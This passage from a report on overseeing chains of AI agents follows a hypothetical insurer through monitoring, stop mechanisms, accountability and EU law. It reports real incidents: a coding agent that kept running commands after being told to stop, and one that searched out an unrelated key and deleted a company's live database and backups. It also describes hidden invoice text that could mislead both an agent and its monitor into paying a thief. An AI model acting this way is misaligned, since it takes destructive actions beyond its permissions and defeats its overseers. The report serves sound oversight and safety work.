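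The record also has to be trustworthy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found few systems whose developers reported keeping tamper-evident records, which reveal any later changes. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tested the whole path from source to outcome. They built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some systems.

Agents can damage the record of their own work. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. The insurer's harness should therefore write the record and store it where no agent has permission to change it.

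A reviewer cannot read a full record in six minutes. The top of her screen should show the plumber's report, the photographs, the relevant clause of the policy and any point where a summary departs from its source, with the rest a click away. With 2,000 claims a day, software should find those departures, and it will probably need to be another model.

### Other models as assistants

Models can help a supervisor by filtering out clear cases, flagging suspicious ones or summarising long files. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, explains that a monitor's warning can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. It adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

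The insurer's reviewers spend five hours a day checking 50 random ordinary claims. They catch 70% of the errors in those claims, or about four a day. Suppose instead that an assistant model compares the documents with the decision in all 1,900 ordinary claims and picks the 50 most suspicious. If half of its picks contain an error, the reviewers will find 17 or 18 in the same five hours at the same catch rate.

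The assistant's summaries are riskier than its flags, because a reviewer may read them instead of the documents and be no better able to judge the decision than before. The insurer could require the assistant to quote its source, so that the reviewer can check in seconds whether "long-standing leak" matches the plumber's "had probably been dripping for a while."

The errors the assistant misses are harder to deal with. It shares the intake agent's model, so it may fail to catch that agent's misreadings. The reviewers would not notice, because many of the claims they receive would contain real errors. To find out what the assistant misses, they could spend 40 of their 50 reviews on flagged claims and ten on random unflagged claims, and they would still find about 15 errors a day.

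An attacker may also be able to fool both models at once. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe a circular dependency in which hidden instructions that mislead an agent can also mislead the model that judges it. At the insurer, one line of white text on an uploaded invoice might lead the intake agent to treat a claim as valid and the assistant not to flag it. They also cite evidence that even models specially trained as judges become much less accurate on unfamiliar material.

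A third model that checks the second would raise the same question. To end the series, the insurer needs checks that do not rely on a model's judgment. For example, an ordinary program can compare the bank account on a payment with the one in the customer's contract, and a person can read a sample of original files.

Wang, Li and Tian argue that human participation is more basic than any automatic judge, partly because companies treat it that way. As of April 2026, all 21 agent products they examined relied on people to approve actions, set limits or write rules, and none used a model to check every action against the user's inferred intent. This part of the argument is now dated, because in August Claude Code handed most approvals to a classifier, which had blocked 89% of dangerous commands in its maker's trial. Wide use of human approval is also weak evidence that it works, and Wang, Li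 and Tian complain that it turns users into "OK-button machines".

Their better argument is that a person's instructions leave out some facts about what she wants, and no model can supply information it doesn't have. Yang and colleagues' test supports this, because most of the actions that the checkers wrongly approved broke limits nobody had stated. The argument is a stronger reason for people to write the rules than for them to approve each action.

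Automatic monitoring may also become less dependable, since frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Supervision or joint work

All these aids assume a supervisor who stands outside the work and waits for something to correct. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) call this negative control, because the person acts only when something goes wrong, and they think it is itself the problem. When people whose awareness and skills have faded fail to step in properly, organisations often respond with more automation, which makes the next failure even harder for a person to handle.

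Modern models make monitoring harder still. Because their behaviour is difficult to predict, a supervisor doesn't know exactly what normal work looks like and may not recognise a departure from it. Tsamados and colleagues therefore favour positive control, in which people and machines share the work throughout and change roles as the situation demands. They set four requirements for such a team:

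- Its members need a shared picture of the task, their roles and each other's limits.
- They need to tell each other about new facts, doubts and malfunctions.
- An agent should be able to commit to a course of action, so that any departure from it serves as a warning.
- The team should develop conventions from experience, such as which situations always go to a person.

On a high-stakes claim, the assessment agent might tell the officer that it can't work out where the pipe is. She would phone the plumber, and the agent would redo its assessment using the plumber's answer. By the time they reached a decision, she would know the case well enough to disagree.

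Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that this approach lacks testing in real conditions. They cite a review of 76 experiments on human-machine teams, mostly run in laboratories with simulations and computer games. They note that research on teams concentrates on performance and has no clear measures of whether a team obeys the law. They also argue that models need people to prompt them and check their output at every turn. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is after the 1,000-agent Fermat run, which no researcher steered.

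Joint work also takes time. At 15 minutes a claim, the insurer's 100 high-stakes claims a day would take 25 hours, but its reviewers have only 15. The insurer could use joint work for the hardest of these claims and review the others.

Critics of the team idea reply that someone must still be able to overrule the machine. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, quotes Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI and accepts AI as a collaborator but not as a partner with the same roles and responsibilities, because only the human is accountable. Tsamados and colleagues agree that some decisions require a morally accountable party and that an AI system can't be one. One definition of teaming they draw on also requires that people can step in, revise goals and add constraints.

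If roles change during the work, it may still be unclear who has the right to stop it at a given moment. The insurer could let every other role vary but give a named officer on each shift the power to halt the chain. No agent could refuse a halt or reassign that power. *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (van Diggelen, 2019) likewise combines teamwork with firm conditions for control: the person must be free to choose, be able to affect the system, and have enough time and understanding to decide.

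### What a stop has to reach

Telling an agent to stop is the simplest way to halt it, but it doesn't always work. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the software founder Jer Crane recounts a December 2025 case involving the coding tool Cursor. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Tests by Paliskara and colleagues showed that an agent in a chain may also fail to read the message in time.

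A dependable stop therefore has to work through the harness and the systems the agents act on, regardless of what the agents do. It has four parts.

| What the stop must do | At the insurer | What happens if this part is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reach every agent | The harness halts all four agents and any copies working in parallel | The decision agent stops, but the payment agent works through its backlog |
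| Withdraw credentials | The bank and the mail system reject the agents' keys | An agent that missed the signal can still move money |
| Halt queued actions | Payments and letters that are waiting stay where they are | Approved payments leave after every agent has stopped |
| Leave a safe state | Each claim is either complete or in a person's hands | After the restart, the chain pays some customers twice |

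If an insurer withdraws its payment agent's key halfway through a transfer, the money may leave without an entry in the claim file. For an ordinary fault, the supervising officer should therefore hold the queue, let transfers in progress finish and then withdraw the keys. If someone is stealing money, she should withdraw the keys at once and have staff reconcile the accounts afterwards.

A safe state also has to last through the restart. Zhu and Cai observe that an agent's goals, memory, credentials and obligations may each survive an interruption. If a false precedent caused the trouble and remains in the file of settled claims, the restarted chain will repeat the mistake. Stopping can also do harm, so a family waiting for temporary housing money needs someone who can pay them manually while the chain is down.

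The officer will hesitate if her only choice is to halt all 2,000 claims. She should also be able to hold a single claim, all refusals for one reason, or everything from one agent.

### Stopping another company's agents

Suppose the assessment agent buys repair estimates from a supplier's agent, which hires an agent from a third company. The insurer can't switch off either outside agent. It can refuse results that arrive after the stop, and its contract can require the supplier to pass the stop on and confirm it within a set time. The insurer has no agreement with the third company, so it would depend on the supplier to pass the stop on. Each extra company adds delay and another chance that the message gets lost.

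Credentials that expire reduce this dependence. The insurer could give outside agents keys that last five minutes and renew them only while the chain is running normally. If it stops renewing them, every outside agent loses access within five minutes, even one the insurer doesn't know about. Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software and data, uses short-lived keys in the connection it built for AI agents, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Expiry protects only the insurer's own systems and can't make the supplier delete a customer's photographs that its agent has already copied.

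### The timing condition

A stop prevents harm only if it comes soon enough:

time to detect + time to decide + time to spread the stop < time to harm

Suppose the insurer releases its approved payments every 15 minutes. One afternoon, hidden text in an uploaded invoice causes the agents to replace customers' bank details with a thief's. A monitoring program takes ten minutes to detect that several payments are going to the same new account. The officer takes five minutes to review them and decide, and the stop takes two minutes to reach every agent and queue. Stopping the agents takes 17 minutes in total, so the first stolen payment has already gone out.

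The officer has 15 minutes at best. A payment that the agents approve just after a release waits almost 15 minutes for the next one, but a payment they approve a minute before a release goes out a minute later. The insurer therefore needs a minimum wait. Keeping every payment in the queue for at least 30 minutes, or two payment cycles, would give the officer 13 minutes to spare. At 2,000 claims spread over 24 hours, about 42 would be waiting at any time, and customers would get their money only half an hour later.

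The insurer would still need the hold even if it responded faster. It could let the monitoring program pause payments automatically, which would remove the officer's five minutes, but the remaining 12 minutes would still be too long for a payment approved late in the cycle. An automatic pause is worth having anyway, because a false alarm delays only a few payments and the officer can take her time deciding whether to resume them.

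The insurer should use its slow cases for this calculation, not its averages. If detection usually takes 10 minutes but 25 on a busy night, the total rises to 32 minutes and the hold is too short. At three in the morning, the decision might wait hours for someone to wake up, unless an officer is on call or the program can hold payments until morning.

Detecting a problem is often the slowest step in stopping it. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring of test runs among the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work. Staff can use logs to explain the harm after a run, but by then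 it is too late to intervene.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Crane, gave a routine task to Cursor's coding agent, which was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data.

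The agent had no key for this, so it searched for one and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. With one command, the agent deleted the live database and the backups that PocketOS kept in the same volume. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane told Aquino that he was at his computer at the time and learned something was wrong when people began texting him that systems were down. The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails, because the newest backup he could reach was three months old.

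Railway recovered the data that weekend from separate backups it keeps for disasters. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is poor evidence of what went wrong because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an accusing question. The command and the permissions on the key are much better evidence.

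The agent broke a written rule against destructive actions. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice, and that companies must build enforced limits into access keys and the systems that carry out commands. A stop button would not have helped, since nobody can detect a fault, decide and act in nine seconds.

Crane also wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. This might have prevented the deletion if the reviewer had seen a clear description, such as "Deletes the live database and all its backups." The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, from which a hurried reviewer would have learned very little.

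A narrower key would have blocked the command. Crane wrote that Railway's keys couldn't be limited this way. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, replied that narrower keys existed but conceded that setup didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, a narrow key closes only one route, and an agent that searches for keys may find another key.

Delayed deletion would probably have mattered most. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing anything, and the customer could undo the deletion. The agent used an older route that had no delay. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him ample time to undo the deletion, regardless of which key the agent had found or which rule it had broken. Railway has since added the delay to that route and to the backups.

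A delay can't help when the harm is disclosure. Zhong and colleagues note that once an agent has read a secret, that can't be undone. Among the incidents they studied where the outcome was known, full recovery was impossible in 40%. The insurer therefore has to prevent access to customers' bank details and medical records. It could start by listing every key that its four agents could find, including keys in files unrelated to claims, and checking what each one opens.

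## Deciding who answers for the outcome, and what the law requires

Crane, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway all had a part in the loss of PocketOS's database, but none of them decided to delete the data. A chain of agents adds more such parties, so a company has to settle who answers for the chain's decisions before one goes wrong.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any of them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. No single person's mistake explains the injuries, because the software had faults, the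 machine's makers had left out hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and they were slow to believe reports from hospitals.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents spread knowledge and control, as well as responsibility, across different parties. The company that trains a model understands it best, but can't foresee every combination of tools and permissions that others will give it. The company that uses the agent knows the setting but can't see inside the model.

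The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where nobody deserves blame. This differs from the problem of many hands, where several people may each deserve some. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that if a machine learns as it runs, neither can predict its behaviour well enough for blame to be fair.

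Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that chooses to bomb soldiers trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could act unpredictably, the commander didn't control its choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for each death.

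The wrongly refused water-damage claim is a case of many hands. The engineer knew that the summaries dropped words like "probably", and the claims manager could have asked what the agents read. A true responsibility gap would require a failure that nobody could reasonably have expected, such as wrong refusals that occur only when two agents' otherwise harmless habits combine. Even then, someone chose to let the chain refuse claims while knowing that its behaviour was hard to predict, and that person can answer for the choice. This argument is weaker when that person has left the company, or when ten people each approved a small part of the choice.

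### The reviewer as a moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure, even if they had limited control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in an article of that name (2019). By taking the blame, they protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

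Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Public accounts of both accidents focused on human error.

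The insurer's reviewers fit the description well. Each is the last person to see a refusal, and her name is on it. The upstream agents wrote the text she reads, and managers set how many claims she gets and how long she has for each.

Careful work doesn't protect her either. Even when all three reviewers are careful, together they approve three or four wrong high-stakes decisions a day. Over 250 working days, that is about 860 wrong decisions, or nearly 290 per reviewer, even though each performed as the insurer expected. If one of hers leaves a family homeless, an investigator will find her approval in the record and the plumber's report in the file she had open.

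A reviewer is at fault if she approves a letter unread when she has six minutes, the original documents and the power to hold it. Elish's point is about people who lacked that control. An investigator can't tell the two kinds of reviewer apart from the signature alone, and so needs to know the conditions under which the reviewer signed.

### Matching responsibility to authority

The simplest remedy is to hold people responsible only for what they could have changed. The reviewer would answer for missing a conflict between two documents on her screen. The claims manager would answer for the reviewer's caseload and for what the screen leaves out, and the executives would answer for the number of reviewers.

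This rule protects the reviewer, but a company could abuse it. If the insurer gave nobody the authority to question the intake agent's summaries, nobody would be responsible for them. The rule therefore also has to require that when an auditor finds a consequential step that no one has the power to change, the insurer either gives someone that power or removes the step from the chain.

A company can also name an owner for each hand-off. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes how the accounting and consulting firm PwC similarly divided responsibility for a three-agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the purpose is appropriate and makes sure that people oversee the system. A risk team advises on controls. The developers maintain the agents and watch for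 changes in the underlying models. Staff check and approve the drafts they use.

If someone at the insurer had owned the hand-off from intake to assessment, that person would have had to list what the summaries leave out, and would probably have noticed that they omitted the pipe's location. But five hand-offs with five owners could recreate the problem of many hands, since each owner could show that the information had passed as specified. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, the teams of agents that recovered had one coder with authority over every file. People aren't coding agents, but the insurer has the same reason to make one person responsible for whether customers get the right answer, with authority over all five hand-offs.

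PwC's arrangement also suits its task better than it would suit the insurer's, because a consultant expects to rewrite a draft, while a reviewer who gets a finished refusal has to find a reason to object.

### Strict moral answerability

Both remedies involve finding someone who could have prevented the harm. Baum and colleagues instead propose that the principal should answer for it regardless of fault. They call this "strict moral answerability", an idea from earlier work by their co-author Maximilian Kiener.

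A person is answerable for a harm if others can properly demand that she explain or justify it. She can be answerable without being blameworthy, because the duty to answer comes from her role. A driver has to guard against collisions because she is driving, and someone who sets agents to work has to guard against the harm they might do. If that harm occurs, she has to account for it even if she took every reasonable precaution.

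She can reply with a justification, showing that nothing wrong was done, or with an excuse, conceding the mistake and explaining why she couldn't have been expected to prevent it. She may also show that the harm lay outside her role or that her agents didn't cause it. If none of these applies, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise. Blame becomes appropriate only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

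The people whose interests her precautions were meant to protect have the right to demand this answer, even if nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted as it did. So the insurer couldn't end the conversation with the customer by writing that the system had decided.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for something they had no opportunity to avoid. If a harm was unforeseeable, the principal had no chance to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that the principal had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type.

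How well the reply works depends on how broadly one describes the type. Everyone who automates claims can take precautions against wrongful refusals, but hardly anyone could do so against "a refusal caused by these two agents' habits on a leap day". The broad description seems right for the insurer, because the customer's loss is the same whichever fault caused it, and the insurer can reduce wrongful refusals in general through sampling and appeals.

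Baum and colleagues conclude that their account leaves an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. If the insurer wrote careful rules and the agents failed to follow them because of a design fault, both the insurer and the agents' provider may be fully answerable, and neither's responsibility reduces the other's.

This helps the customer, who needn't work out which company was at fault before she asks. But an explanation takes little effort, and an insurer could send a sincere apology for each of the day's 230 wrong outcomes without changing its agents. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question, and their account doesn't cover companies or agents that negotiate with each other. Their argument gives the insurer a good moral rule, but the customer also needs enforceable duties.

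### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies most of its human oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the high-risk uses, which for insurance are risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. Home and motor claims aren't on the list, so the insurer's chain probably falls outside these duties, even when it rejects a claim for a family's only home. If the insurer used the same chain to price health insurance, the duties would apply.

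Whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for, which is hard to determine for agents that have many possible uses. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft guidelines from the European Commission, published in May 2026, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if other documents suggest that such uses are feasible. A vendor of general-purpose agents might therefore have to design them for human oversight even if a customer uses them only to deal with burst pipes.

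None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

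A lighter duty applies to every company that uses AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. The Act used to require companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since the amendment, they only have to take measures to support its development. The insurer must therefore take steps to help its reviewers understand the agents, but it doesn't have to prove that they do.

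### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it into service under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", and each item is harder to satisfy in a chain of agents.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What makes it harder in a chain |
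|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Each agent has its own limits, and some failures arise only between agents |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | She may be aware of it and still lack the evidence to disagree |
| Interpret the output correctly | The refusal she sees depends on a summary and a finding that she may not see |
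| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reversing a refusal doesn't remove it from the file of settled claims |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | One stop has to reach four agents, their queues and any outside supplier |

The wording refers throughout to "the system" and its "output", as if a person faced one machine that produced one result. Gardhouse and colleagues call the list naive about agents because it assumes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that someone can halt or reverse it. They add that an agent's provider can't explain its limits without details of the underlying model, and that the model's developer isn't required to disclose enough of them.

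Baum and colleagues read the same article less strictly. It requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context, and they think that rules written beforehand, readable records and a way to revise the rules can satisfy much of its list. Their reading fits the flexible wording better, but that wording also leaves a provider room to decide that very little oversight is proportionate, and no court can correct that decision before the duties apply.

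### What the Act asks of the company that uses the system

Article 26 covers deployers, the companies that use a high-risk system. They must follow the provider's instructions for using and monitoring the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Where a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about people, they must tell those people that it is being used.

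How much this requires is disputed. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers have to specify oversight measures but deployers don't clearly have to carry them out, which would be odd, since deployers are closest to the consequences. But Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, so a deployer that ignored those measures would not be following the instructions. The criticism is stronger where the instructions give little detail, because the deployer's duty to monitor is only as demanding as the instructions.

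Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how many decisions one person may oversee or how long she should have for each. The insurer could give a trained reviewer full authority to overrule the agents, then send her 670 claims a day. It would have to argue that she had the "necessary support". A regulator would have some room to object, but the insurer would have no figure to plan with.

### Real human involvement under the GDPR

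The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has no list of high-risk uses, so it covers the home and motor claims that the AI Act leaves out. A refusal to pay 6,000 euros under a contract very probably affects the customer enough to fall under Article 22, which limits solely automated decisions and which the court interpreted in the SCHUFA case.

A company may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person gives explicit consent. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The insurer could argue that 2,000 claims a day make automation necessary, but it would have to show that it had no less intrusive way to handle them.

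Companies can avoid these conditions by putting a person into the process, which gives them a reason to create the sort of reviewer Elish describes. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a person who routinely applies an automated result without any real influence on it doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

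By that standard, a reviewer who spends 27 seconds on a claim and sees one line about it provides only token oversight. The review probably counts as meaningful if the reviewer has six minutes, the plumber's report and the power to overrule the agents. If the insurer reviews its 100 high-stakes claims this way, it can treat those as human decisions. The other 1,900 remain automated, so those customers must be able to get a human review on request.

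A careful reviewer misses three or four wrong refusals a day. Because she took a real part in those decisions, Article 22 no longer guarantees the affected customers a second review, although they may need one as much as anyone else. The insurer should offer everyone the same appeal.

Article 22 also refers to "a decision", which suggests a single moment when a human is or isn't present. The SCHUFA ruling loosened this reading by treating an upstream score as the decision when lenders relied on it heavily. So a reviewer at the end of the insurer's chain may not be enough if the outcome was settled at intake and she can't see how. In 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. For a chain, that explanation has to cover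 every agent whose work shaped the result.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so a company should check the current wording before designing a process around its details.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore has a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents. IMDA published it in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework says organisations remain accountable for what their agents do and should divide responsibilities among their own teams and with the outside companies involved.

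The framework gives more practical guidance on human approvers than the European texts do. It recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and written reasons from the reviewer when the risk is high. If the people who should approve an action can't be reached, the system should refuse it by default.

In a chain of agents, each supplier can supervise its own agent, but only the company that runs the orchestrator can see every hand-off. That company should therefore be responsible for coordinating oversight across the chain. Otherwise, each supplier may have a person watching its own agent while nobody compares what one agent sent with what the next one used.

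### When the assessment agent belongs to a vendor

Suppose the insurer replaces its assessment agent with an outside vendor's agent, which runs on a third company's model. The intake agent sends the vendor a summary of each claim, and the vendor's agent returns "covered" or "not covered" with an estimate. The insurer still runs the other three agents and passes the work between them.

| Who | What they must be able to do | Where the duties fall short |
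|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Handle customers' data as the insurer instructs and help it answer their requests | Unless the contract says so, it may not have to announce a new model or show which sentence led to a finding |
| Insurer | Explain a refusal, have a person reconsider it and reverse it | It can't see how the vendor's agent reached its finding |
| Reviewer | Read the relevant evidence and overrule the agents | No rule sets a maximum caseload |
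| Customer | Get a human review, state her case and contest the result | She may not realise that the refusal could be wrong |

Under the GDPR, the insurer would normally be the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor a "processor", which handles data on its behalf. The regulation deals with chains of processors fairly well. A processor needs the controller's permission to bring in another company, must impose the same data protection obligations on it, and stays fully liable to the controller if that company fails to meet them. This resembles Tomašev and colleagues' delegation scheme, in which an agent can't blame the one it hired. But these obligations concern personal data, so they don't require the vendor to be right about whether a slow leak is covered.

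If the insurer used the chain to price health insurance, the duties under the AI Act would depend on where the system begins and ends. An insurer that assembles the whole chain and puts it into service under its own name is probably both the provider and the deployer of one large system. It would then have to manage the risks of every hand-off, and Article 25 would require a written agreement in which the vendor promised to provide the necessary information and technical access.

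If the vendor's agent instead counts as a high-risk system of its own and the insurer only deploys it, the vendor writes the agent's instructions and the insurer assigns someone to watch it. A fact lost between the intake agent and the vendor's agent appears in neither company's documents. The closest rule requires the deployer to ensure that its input data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The insurer arguably breaches this duty if a summary omits an applicant's recovery from an illness, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the rule seems to be written for a check at the time of deployment, whereas an intake agent writes new summaries all day.

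The insurer could also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk system by giving it a new purpose, which would make the insurer its provider. Article 25, as amended in 2026, then requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to allow access for testing. The original provider does not have these duties if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its agent for high-risk use. An insurer that did so anyway would have all the provider's obligations but would have no right to the information it needs to meet them. Baum and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether a deployer could become a provider just by writing a detailed agenda for an agent.

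A contract can close much of this gap. IMDA advises organisations to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection with outside suppliers, and to ask for logs, narrow access keys and a separate identity for each agent. If a supplier won't provide these, the organisation should look elsewhere, build its own agent or give the supplier's agent less to do. Besides the duty to pass on a stop, three terms matter most for the insurer:

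- Every finding comes with the policy clause and the sentence from the customer's documents that support it.
- The vendor gives notice before it changes the model or brings in another company, so that the insurer can rerun its tests.
- The vendor keeps its logs for as long as a customer can appeal, and lets the insurer read them.

The insurer would also have to send the vendor the original documents, because an agent can't quote a plumber's report it never received. A small insurer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large vendor. In that case, it could have its own staff assess the 100 high-stakes claims instead of the vendor's agent.

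The customer isn't a party to that contract and can't enforce it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that she can't sue over a breach of the AI Act either, although she can complain to an authority and use other laws. Her insurance policy gives her a stronger position because it obliges the insurer to pay for covered damage, even if the insurer proves that the vendor's agent made the mistake. But to enforce the policy, she has to suspect that the refusal is wrong, and a polite letter about "gradual damage" gives her little reason to suspect that.

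## Testing whether the oversight works

A customer who doesn't suspect a mistake won't appeal, so the insurer's reviewers may be her only protection. The insurer assumes careful reviewers will catch 70% of the errors they see, but nobody has measured this. The true figure could be much closer to 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's trial of permission prompts.

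### Proof before use

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm if nobody checks whether the oversight works. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies ask. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can adopt a doubtful tool on the grounds that an official will check its output. If the tool then harms someone, the vendor and the agency can both avoid responsibility.

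Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification through a democratic process. An insurer doesn't seek public approval for its software, but it could produce the evidence by testing its reviewers before the chain sends its first refusal.

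People do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and point to cases where operators identified errors, and Green cites a case in which staff overrode many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites newer studies of three AI agent systems in which agents did better with a person in the loop than alone. But the person may have helped by supplying missing information or choosing a better approach, so these results don't show that people would notice when a finished decision was wrong.

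Another reply is that Green's standard could be unfair to algorithms, since nobody asks claims handlers to prove that they decide well without an algorithm. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, likewise cautions that people's decisions are not always better or more transparent. This is a good reason to compare the chain under human review with the realistic alternatives, the chain alone and claims handlers alone.

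Later evidence mostly supports Green's doubts. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks provided. The researchers had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome.

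Results varied widely around that average. Participants fixed the hardest defect 8% of the time and the easiest 75% of the time. Beginners fixed 17% of defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. The rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their first-round results, but practice may explain part of the rise.

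These results support Green's proposal because they show that nobody can assume how often people catch errors without measuring it for the people, errors and conditions in question. They don't show that people are incapable of oversight. The need for measurement affects many systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

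### What an override rate leaves out

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers change. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests it only as a starting point for further investigation.

Suppose the insurer's reviewers look at all 2,000 decisions in a day and override 60, or 3%. About 230 of the decisions (11.5%) are wrong. If every override corrected an error, the reviewers caught 60 of the 230, or 26%. If 20 of the overrides replaced a right decision with a wrong one, they caught 40 of the 230, or 17%.

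A high override rate is also hard to interpret. At 15%, the reviewers would override 300 decisions. They might have caught all 230 errors and wrongly changed 70 sound decisions, or caught 115 errors and wrongly changed 185. Someone who overrode 15% of decisions at random would catch about 35 errors. The rate would also rise if the agents got worse and the reviewers stayed the same.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates these possibilities. A hit is a wrong decision that the reviewer stops, and a miss is a wrong decision that she lets through. A false alarm is a right decision that she stops. The hit rate is the same as her catch rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right decisions she stops. Then

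override rate = error rate × hit rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

Ordinary records give the insurer only the override rate. It needs cases with known answers to find the rest. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on agents. The researchers corrupted a sub-agent's answers to questions that the agent above it could usually answer alone. Across 14 models, the agent above overrode the wrong answers 26.8% of the time on average at one level of corruption and 19.9% at another. These override rates are also hit rates, because every answer was wrong. This is another reason not to expect the insurer's decision agent to correct mistakes made earlier in the chain.

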